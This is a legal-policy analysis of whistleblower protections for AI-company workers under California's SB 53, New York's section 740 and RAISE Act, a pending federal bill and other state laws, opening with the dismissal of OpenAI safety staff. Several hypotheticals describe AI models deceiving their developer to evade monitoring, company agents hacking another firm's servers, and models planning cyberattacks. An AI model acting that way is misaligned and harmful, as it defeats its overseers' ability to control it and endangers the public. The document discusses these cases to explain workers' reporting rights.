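OpenAI dismissed three more members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency.

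OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, the testing organisation it had asked to examine the break-in.

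The three dispute this. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, wrote that the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

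As safety researchers, Korbak and Balesni have a good claim to be covered employees. But SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient of protected reports, even though OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. If OpenAI proved that it dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, it could have a defence under SB 53, since that reason would be independent of any protected report.

His complaints inside the company would be a better basis for a claim. RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly warned about losing the ability to monitor the internal reasoning of AI agents. If he warned his managers, they are among the recipients SB 53 covers. He would also have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe that losing this ability created a catastrophic danger or broke a promise in OpenAI's safety framework,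 and that his warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

In a joint letter of 8 October, the three wrote that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. If covered employees were afraid to use their rights under SB 53, a court deciding on a temporary injunction would have to consider that.

### Has anyone used the law?

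As of late 2026, no court appears to have decided a case under section 1107.1. No worker is publicly known to have sued under it, and the state has not announced any penalty for retaliation against an AI worker. Beiermeister does not seem to have brought a claim, and none of the three researchers had announced one by 9 October. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face break-in and relies on other laws.

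Workers may have used SB 53 without anyone outside knowing, because their reports, the companies' internal channels and any arbitration are all closed to the public. A worker can also settle before filing anything, and the settlement may forbid her to discuss it. The Attorney General's first yearly report, due in 2027, should be the first official indication of whether covered employees have reported to him. The report does not have to cover retaliation, so the public may still learn about punished workers only if they sue or speak to the press.

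## How does New York protect AI whistleblowers?

The RAISE Act has no section on employees, although its first two versions did, so AI workers in New York depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Since January 2022, section 740 has protected workers who report a danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and it covers more people and more dangers than SB 53. But workers usually have to tell their employer before they tell the state, and retaliation is harder to prove than in California.

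### The employee section in the early drafts

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on 27 March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. Two amended versions, prints A and B, followed on 3 June and 9 June, according to Open States, which tracks state legislation.

The first text of the bill, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set out employees' rights in section 1422, and print A kept that section. A large developer could not stop employees from telling the company or the Attorney General about a risk of critical harm, or retaliate against those who did. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a crime with "limited human intervention". Employees needed reasonable cause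 to believe that the company's activities posed an "unreasonable or substantial" risk of such harm, but they were protected "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law".

Unlike SB 53, section 1422 protected ordinary employees whatever their job, so an engineer who trained models to write code and found a danger by accident would have qualified. It also covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. But for ordinary employees, the section used a Labor Law definition that covers a "mechanic, workingman or laborer", and a company might have disputed whether a research scientist is any of these.

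The section would also have bound the developer's contractors. A firm that tested models for a developer, for example, would have broken the law by firing one of its own employees for going to the Attorney General. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

The section's remedies were more limited. An employee could ask a court for a temporary injunction, and the Attorney General could seek up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the worker, but the section did not mention lost wages. It also did not require an anonymous reporting channel. It protected reports to the Attorney General but not to any federal agency, and its threshold of 100 victims was about twice SB 53's.

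### When the Legislature dropped it

Print B of the RAISE Act, which both houses passed on 12 June 2025, has no section on employees, and its section 1422 covers penalties. The employee protections were therefore removed between 3 and 9 June, six months before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports instead that the March 2026 amendment removed the whistleblower protections. Cooley seems to have compared the amended Act with print A, an earlier draft. The "original" law it describes also required a yearly independent audit and covered only developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single model, and both rules are in print A but not in print B. The March text names the B prints, S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B, as the source of the article it repeals. MultiState's *New York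 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) is more accurate because it places the protections in earlier drafts.

Neither sponsor appears to have explained the cut publicly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks the Act lacks whistleblower rules probably because New York already had a general law, section 740, that might apply. That may be right, but section 740 was just as broad in March 2025, when Gounardes included the employee section. Print B also dropped the audit, a duty to write a safety protocol before training a very large model, and rules against using affiliated companies to avoid liability. All of these were burdens on developers, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had been circulating a memo against the bill, according to thezvi in *RTFB*. The employee section may have been cut for the same reason. Print B then passed the Assembly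 by 119 votes to 22 and the Senate by 58 to 1, so it is hard to tell whether the bill needed the cuts to pass.

*Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post from December 2025, expressed regret about most of the cuts to the bill but found the removal of its whistleblower protections "less exciting", since SB 53 and section 1102.5 seemed to provide the same ones. These California laws provide only some of those protections, even to workers in California, and an engineer in Manhattan normally cannot use them.

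New York had another chance to add whistleblower protections that winter. AI companies had been asking for a bill closer to SB 53, and Gov. Kathy Hochul proposed changes to the RAISE Act to match it, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. She signed the bill on the condition that lawmakers would amend it in 2026. The amended text borrows most of SB 53 but leaves out its whistleblower chapter.

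The March amendment removed a ban that would have given whistleblowers more to report. The version Hochul signed in December forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the deployment. Releasing a dangerous enough model would itself have been a violation that any worker could report.

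### What section 740 protects

Until 2022 a worker could rely on section 740 only if her employer had actually broken the law and the violation also created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York's Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) called that version "extremely narrow". The amendment that Hochul signed in October 2021 separated the two conditions and no longer requires the worker to be right. An employer now may not retaliate against an employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an activity, policy or practice that she reasonably believes either

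- violates a law, rule or regulation, or
- poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in such an activity or who testify about it to a public body. It applies whether or not reporting was part of the employee's job.

Suppose the engineer who found that her company's model would plan cyberattacks on critical infrastructure works in New York. In California, she would have trouble meeting SB 53's danger test, which excludes attacks that a person directs. New York's Section 740 does not require specific model behavior or a minimum number of victims. An attack on a water plant or a hospital network endangers public safety whoever directs it, and she can describe how the model would help. A researcher who expects a model to sabotage a chemical plant and kill 40 people could also report it without considering whether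 deaths and injuries together would exceed 50.

The danger must still be "specific", so a general fear that AI is advancing too quickly would probably fail. It must also concern health or safety, and in *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), New York's highest court held that fraudulent billing did not. A model that could drain a billion dollars from bank accounts might count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but a New York worker would be better off reporting a breach of law than a danger. No court appears to have decided how section 740 applies to a danger from an AI model.

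### Former staff and contractors

Section 740 defines "employee" to include former employees. An employer may not threaten or penalise them for a protected report, and the definition of retaliation expressly includes acts that would harm a former employee's current or future work, such as blacklisting. The examples do not include exclusion from share sales, which OpenAI threatened in 2024, but a former employee could argue that it penalises her. SB 53 might not cover former employees.

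Section 740 also covers individual independent contractors who work to further the company's business and have no employees of their own, such as a freelance red-teamer hired for only three weeks.

Employees of an outside evaluator still have weak protection. The section covers an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and their employer is the evaluator, not the developer. If the evaluator fired an employee for reporting the developer, that employee might have no claim against either. Print A would have protected these employees, who are probably the largest group affected by the removal of that protection.

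### Who may receive the report

A worker may report to a supervisor or to a public body. A supervisor is someone who directs her work or a manager with authority to correct the problem, so telling a safety team colleague without such authority may not count.

"Public body" is much wider than SB 53's list of outside recipients. It includes federal, state and local agencies, courts, police and prosecutors, as well as Congress, state legislatures, elected local bodies, and their individual members and staff. A New York worker may therefore write to a senator without having to determine whether a senator is an "authority".

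The Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reported that people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. The Council is an elected local body, so section 740 could protect a former employee who described a specific danger there. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, told the Council he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. A warning that broad might not describe a specific danger at one company. He had first raised his concerns on social media, and section 740 does not protect disclosures to the public or the press.

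### Telling the employer first

Section 740's main disadvantage is that a worker who goes to a public body loses protection unless she first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and gave the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. SB 53 and section 1102.5 let a worker go straight to the California Attorney General. New York makes exceptions where:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
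- the worker reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the activity
- the activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem

The last exception will often help at an AI company, where managers usually see safety results before a release. If the engineer's director has read her tests and approved the launch, she can reasonably believe that he knows about the problem and will not change his mind. The exception for imminent danger would be harder to use for a model that is months from release, and in that case she should report inside the company first. The section does not define how long a "reasonable" opportunity to correct the problem lasts, but the launch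 date sets a practical limit, since that opportunity is of little use after the release.

The duty makes anonymity difficult. The engineer could leave an unsigned note for her director, but if the company later fired her, she would have to prove that she wrote it. Unlike SB 53, New York law does not require large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates or report to the board. Every employer must post a notice of employees' rights under section 740, but the notice need not mention AI.

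### What a worker can win

A worker has two years after the retaliation to sue and may ask for a jury, although an arbitration agreement could prevent a trial. The court can order:

- an injunction against further retaliation
- reinstatement to the same or an equivalent job, or pay for future earnings instead
- lost wages, benefits and other remuneration
- her legal costs and attorney's fees
- a civil penalty of up to $10,000
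- punitive damages, if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton

This is a clear improvement on SB 53, under which a worker who reported a danger that broke no law may not recover lost pay. The phrase "other remuneration" should also give a New York engineer a good argument for recovering lost equity.

Retaliation is easier to prove in California, however, because its rules put the heavier burden of proof on the company. Under New York's section 740, the company has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and New York courts generally leave the worker to show that the stated grounds are a pretext. If the company says it dismissed her for copying files to a personal laptop, even a weak explanation may defeat her claim unless she can discredit it. A court may also order her to pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

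Unlike SB 53, section 740 does not bar contracts that stop staff from reporting dangers, so a New York developer could ask its staff to sign a broad confidentiality clause without breaking section 740. If the developer sued an engineer for taking test results to a state agency, she could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation. But the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so she would be much better protected against dismissal than against a trade secrets claim.

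### What the RAISE Act adds in 2027

From 1 January 2027, section 740 will also protect workers who report breaches of the RAISE Act. They could report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a company's failure to follow its published framework, without showing that anyone was in danger.

New York's shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents gives workers a violation to report much earlier than California's does. Suppose a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, and the company confirms this on a Monday. If the company hasn't told the state by Friday, it has broken New York's 72-hour rule. In California it would normally have 15 days.

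Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. An engineer who knows that the company left out an alarming result could report the omission. New York also requires these companies to file a disclosure statement naming their main owners. Failing to keep an accurate statement on file can cost them $1,000 a day, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, and the person most likely to notice a false statement is an accountant or a lawyer, who may not be a covered employee in California.

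According to Cooley, the office in the Department of Financial Services that runs the scheme may write regulations, including further reporting requirements. Section 740 covers violations of any "rule or regulation", so workers could also report violations of the new requirements.

A worker can also report a critical safety incident to that office herself. The office is a state agency and therefore a public body, so section 740 protects her if she has met the duty to tell her employer. SB 53, by contrast, does not include California's Office of Emergency Services in its list of recipients for protected reports. The New York State Senate's amended text exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The office must review reports from companies, but it only "may" review those from the public. The Act does not require the office to keep a worker's name from her employer.

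The RAISE Act bars private lawsuits over violations, and only large frontier developers face its penalties. Neither limit should affect a whistleblower's claim, because the Act preserves rights and remedies under other laws and section 740 does not require the reported violation to carry a fine. A researcher at a small frontier developer could therefore be protected for reporting a misleading statement even though the Attorney General could not penalise the developer for it.

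### The Attorney General's invitation

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI developers to tell the state, which they can do through a confidential online portal (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Mondaq reports that James named the RAISE Act, the state's data security law, known as the SHIELD Act, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act among the laws she could use. The federal law covers hacking, so an employee who saw her company's agents break into another firm's servers could report it without waiting for the RAISE Act to take effect.

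California's Attorney General made a similar appeal in October, but workers who report some of the risks it covered have no protection from dismissal. James's appeal fits New York law better, because section 740 protects reports of dangerous conduct as well as unlawful conduct. Workers who use the portal must still tell their employer first unless an exception applies. A worker who skips this step could lose her protection if the company finds out about the tip.

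On 17 November James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will enforce the state's AI laws and lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team in the country to focus solely on AI, and reports that James was still hiring lawyers for it.

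The unit will have little power over a danger that breaks no law. If the engineer tells James about a risky but lawful release, section 740 protects the engineer's job, but James could not go to court without a legal violation. The March amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have given her grounds to do so.

New York does not pay AI whistleblowers for successful reports under section 740 or the RAISE Act. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give them a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to the Associated Press.

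### Workers outside New York

The RAISE Act probably binds a San Francisco developer whose chatbot New Yorkers use, but section 740 may not protect the developer's staff in San Francisco.

Section 740 does not specify where an employee has to work, and New York courts presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), a discrimination case, the state's highest court rejected a claim by a man who worked in Atlanta because he had not felt the effect of his dismissal in New York, even though his employer had made the decision there. A court would probably treat section 740 similarly. Section 740 would then protect a researcher who works in a developer's Manhattan office, or from home in Brooklyn for a Californian company, but not their colleagues in San Francisco.

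A San Francisco engineer can still send a tip to James's portal, but she would have to rely on California law if the company fired her. SB 53 almost certainly does not cover a report to James. Section 1102.5 protects reports to any government agency about a violation of a "state or federal statute". She could argue that this includes a New York statute, but no court seems to have decided whether it covers the RAISE Act. Since the two states impose nearly the same duties on developers, she would usually be safer reporting the same conduct to California's Attorney General as a breach of SB 53.

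## Would federal law or other states' laws close the gaps?

A pending federal bill would protect contractors and former employees of AI companies who report a danger to officials, even if the danger breaks no law. SB 53 excludes contractors and probably people who report after leaving. The federal bill would not protect workers who warn the public. Other federal proposals would add whistleblower rules but replace some of the state laws workers now rely on. Connecticut and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI.

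### What the federal bill would let workers report

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work. It would therefore bind a start-up that trains a small biology model, or a hospital that uses AI to read scans, as well as OpenAI.

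Workers could report an "AI security vulnerability", which is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. A security engineer who found such a weakness would not have to show, as SB 53 generally requires, that a theft could lead to a catastrophe. They could also report an "AI violation", which means either of two things:

- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
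- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

In each case the worker needs only a reasonable belief. The danger rule has no minimum number of victims and no list of model behaviours, so the engineer whose model would plan cyberattacks could rely on it even though a person would direct the attack. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers this the bill's most important feature. OnLabor prefers the bill to SB 53 because it protects more workers and more kinds of report while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

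Reporting a breach of state law would not by itself support a federal claim. A researcher who reported only that her company had violated SB 53 by ignoring its published safety framework would also need to point to a danger or a federal offence. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend covering breaches of state AI laws too, because states are passing such laws faster than Congress is.

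A worker could report to the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Within the company, she could tell a supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. She would not have to work out whether a senator is a "federal authority" or a compliance officer is a covered employee, two questions that SB 53 leaves open. But the federal bill does not specify whether a state agency counts as a regulator. Gitau and colleagues want it to name state regulators and attorneys general. Without that change, a federal agency would be the safer choice.

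### The problem with "appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues want to delete the bill's words about a failure to respond, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They expect a company to point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and claim that the worker had nothing to report. But they overstate the burden when they write that she must establish both the danger and the inadequate response, because the bill protects a worker who reasonably believes that both exist.

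The words could still hurt a worker who reports early. If the engineer tells her manager about the cyberattack results on the day she gets them, the company has not yet failed to respond, so the bill might not protect her first internal warning, the kind employers should most want. Without the extra words, the bill would use roughly the standard that already protects federal employees.

### Remedies and contracts

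A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill borrows its burdens of proof from a whistleblower law for the aviation industry and, like California's law, puts the heavier burden on the company.

If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation and her legal costs. A worker who reported a lawful danger under SB 53 may not be able to recover any lost pay.

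The bill allows up to six years for a court action, but the aviation law gives workers only 90 days to file the initial complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If that deadline applies along with the procedures the bill borrows from the aviation law, a worker who relied on the six years could lose her claim before reaching court.

No contract could waive these rights, and a worker would not have to go to arbitration first. LawAI had warned that companies could use broad nondisclosure agreements to defeat a whistleblower statute unless it made those agreements unenforceable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the bill as overriding nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements, but the bill would override them only for the reports it protects. A company could still enforce either kind of agreement against someone who gave an interview.

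Trade secret law could also weaken the bill's protection. The bill protects only a "lawful act", and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence covers only suspected violations of law. If the engineer gave an agency her test results to prove a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. The ban on waivers would not prevent this argument, because trade secret law binds her even if she has signed nothing. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

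### What critics would add

Raqda Sayidali, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch support the bill, but argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that it leaves three gaps. The first is that it would help only people who had already spoken, because it would make a silencing agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not punish a company for asking staff to sign one. They cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found that broad nondisclosure agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that. They recommend copying the SEC's rule against such agreements. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already goes further than the federal bill here, since it forbids frontier developers from entering into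 contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

The second gap they identify is that the bill covers people whom a company pays but not unpaid testers. Academics and other outside researchers also find faults in models, and a developer can cut off their access when they find something inconvenient. Gitau and colleagues, who include Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, add the staff of independent evaluators to those left out. They would protect anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

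Congress has extended whistleblower protection in this way before. Since 2013 it has protected employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects the staff of a public company's contractors. Narrow definitions can leave many workers unprotected. According to two of that act's authors, Grassley and Patrick Leahy, the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary.

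The third gap is equity. A court might treat the loss of shares as retaliation and compensate for it, or might find the value of private company shares too speculative to compensate. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch would add a sentence naming equity clawbacks as retaliation.

Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $200 million, compared with California's maximum of $10,000. They would protect workers' visa status, since an employer that sponsors a foreign researcher can threaten her right to stay in the country. They would also have the law presume retaliation if an employer punished a worker within 90 days of her report, unless the employer could show otherwise. However, someone who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a report to gain this presumption.

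### Why the bill is still pending

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in June 2025 to support the bill. Cassidy chaired the committee responsible for it. A year later, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always treats as urgent.

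In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate skip a committee vote and debate if no senator objects. The bill did not pass, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. It is not publicly clear who objected or why.

A single senator can block such a request. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that on 16 September Rand Paul, a Republican, blocked a different bill, which would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. He argued that Congress should understand the technology first, and that a broad mandate could affect everything from search engines to medical software. Grassley's bill would also cover employers throughout the economy,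 but it does not dictate how anyone builds or uses AI. The more relevant objection is that protected reports could expose trade secrets, which OpenAI and Anthropic have argued against other whistleblower proposals. That objection has more force against a bill that covers every employee and contractor.

The wider Senate talks on AI safety have not gone well either. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported doubts that senators could introduce a joint safety bill before the November elections. Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Grassley or a co-sponsor would have to reintroduce the whistleblower bill. The change of control need not hurt it, because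 half of its original sponsors are Democrats.

### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut's approach is narrower than California's and centres on internal channels for reporting risk and on whistleblower protection, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. If Connecticut does not also require published frameworks and incident reports, workers there will have fewer violations to report than in California, and their protection will depend heavily on which dangers the law lets them report.

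An older Connecticut law may do more for someone who wants to warn the public. Section 31-51q of the state's General Statutes makes private employers liable if they discipline or dismiss an employee for exercising free speech rights, unless the speech seriously interferes with her work or her working relationship with the employer. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the state's highest court held that the law can protect even what employees say as part of their job, if it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. An engineer in Connecticut who told a newspaper that a model was dangerous might therefore have a claim. Her company would argue that it could no longer work with her because she took internal matters to the press, and that argument would be strong if she had revealed its secrets.

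Illinois's law on frontier developers, SB 315, requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Tam mentions no protection for employees in it. Illinois workers would not have to rely on one, because the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered reports of dangers as well as reports of lawbreaking since January 2025. It protects employees who report their employer's conduct to a government agency or a supervisor if they believe in good faith that the conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Tech Policy Press says that states mainly protect reports of lawbreaking and names New York as the only exception, but Illinois is another.

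### Would a federal law displace SB 53?

Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law when the two conflict or when Congress expressly displaces state rules. Grassley's bill has no clause on state law, so SB 53 and the general whistleblower statutes should continue to apply alongside it. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed a nuclear worker to pursue a state-law claim even though a federal statute already protected nuclear whistleblowers.

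Other proposals would displace state rules. On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which includes whistleblower protections. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on how companies develop AI models for three years, and that civil society, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised this provision. Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into several bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte hoped for a full House vote in December.

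It is unclear whether federal preemption would include SB 53's employee sections, which are in a different code from its transparency rules. If Congress displaced only the transparency rules, covered employees could still report a catastrophic danger and use the internal channel. Their SB 53 right to report violations would protect almost nothing, because it refers to the displaced rules. But section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal law, so every employee in California could report a breach of the federal rules that replaced them. Workers would lose little if those rules were as strict as the state's.

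Californians would lose much more if a federal act displaced the employee sections. Section 1102.5 would very probably survive, since it applies to every industry and does not regulate how anyone builds a model. But it does not cover dangers that break no law, so workers reporting such dangers would depend on whatever protection the federal act contained. New Yorkers would lose less, because their right to report a danger comes from section 740, a general law that the proposals do not target.

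Anthropic has shared its own draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would protect whistleblowers and override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those subjects match SB 53's transparency rules, not its employee sections, so the employee sections would probably survive. The summary does not describe whom the bill protects or what they may report. Under the framework on which Anthropic based the draft, the rules would bind a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Staff at smaller frontier developers, whom SB 53 protects, might therefore gain nothing from the bill.

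One part of Anthropic's draft would help outside evaluators by requiring them to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. A developer could hardly enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a report that federal law required, although it might still choose a different evaluator next time.

President Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress by ordering federal agencies in December 2025 to identify and challenge those they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress blocks it.

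In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations that want stricter AI laws asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal minimum. They mentioned whistleblower protection only as one of several further measures that deserve attention, not as part of the minimum they expected of a federal law.

### A contractor who sees a lawful danger

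Suppose a company hires a freelance red-teamer in San Francisco for three weeks. She finds that its model will plan attacks on power stations, and the company decides to release it anyway. If the law does not treat her as an employee, SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not protect her. Grassley's bill would cover her, and the decision to release the model would be good evidence that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Under the bill, she could write to a federal agency or a senator.

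Her position would be weaker if a staffing agency paid her. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for providing work to them. The agency would pay her but the developer would get the work, so each could deny being her employer. The amendment for people with access to a non-public system would settle the question in her favour.

Anthropic's draft would help her only if its whistleblower section covered contractors and dangers that break no law. In Illinois she might qualify under the general Whistleblower Act, which defines employees broadly enough to include some contractors. Connecticut's new law would help her only if it covered contractors.

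### A former employee who wants to speak

A safety researcher who left a developer last month could take the same concern to Congress under Grassley's bill, which expressly covers former employees and forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". She could argue that this stops the company from excluding her from a share sale as punishment, which SB 53 may allow. Compensation for the lost sale would be harder to win because the bill does not mention equity.

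State law would help a former employee less. Connecticut's free speech statute covers discipline and dismissal, which a company cannot impose on someone who has already left. No proposal for replacing state rules is known to expressly protect former employees.

If a worker went to a newspaper instead, even Grassley's bill would leave her bound by any confidentiality or non-disparagement clause she had signed. Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would protect public disclosure only when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. No senator has publicly taken it up.
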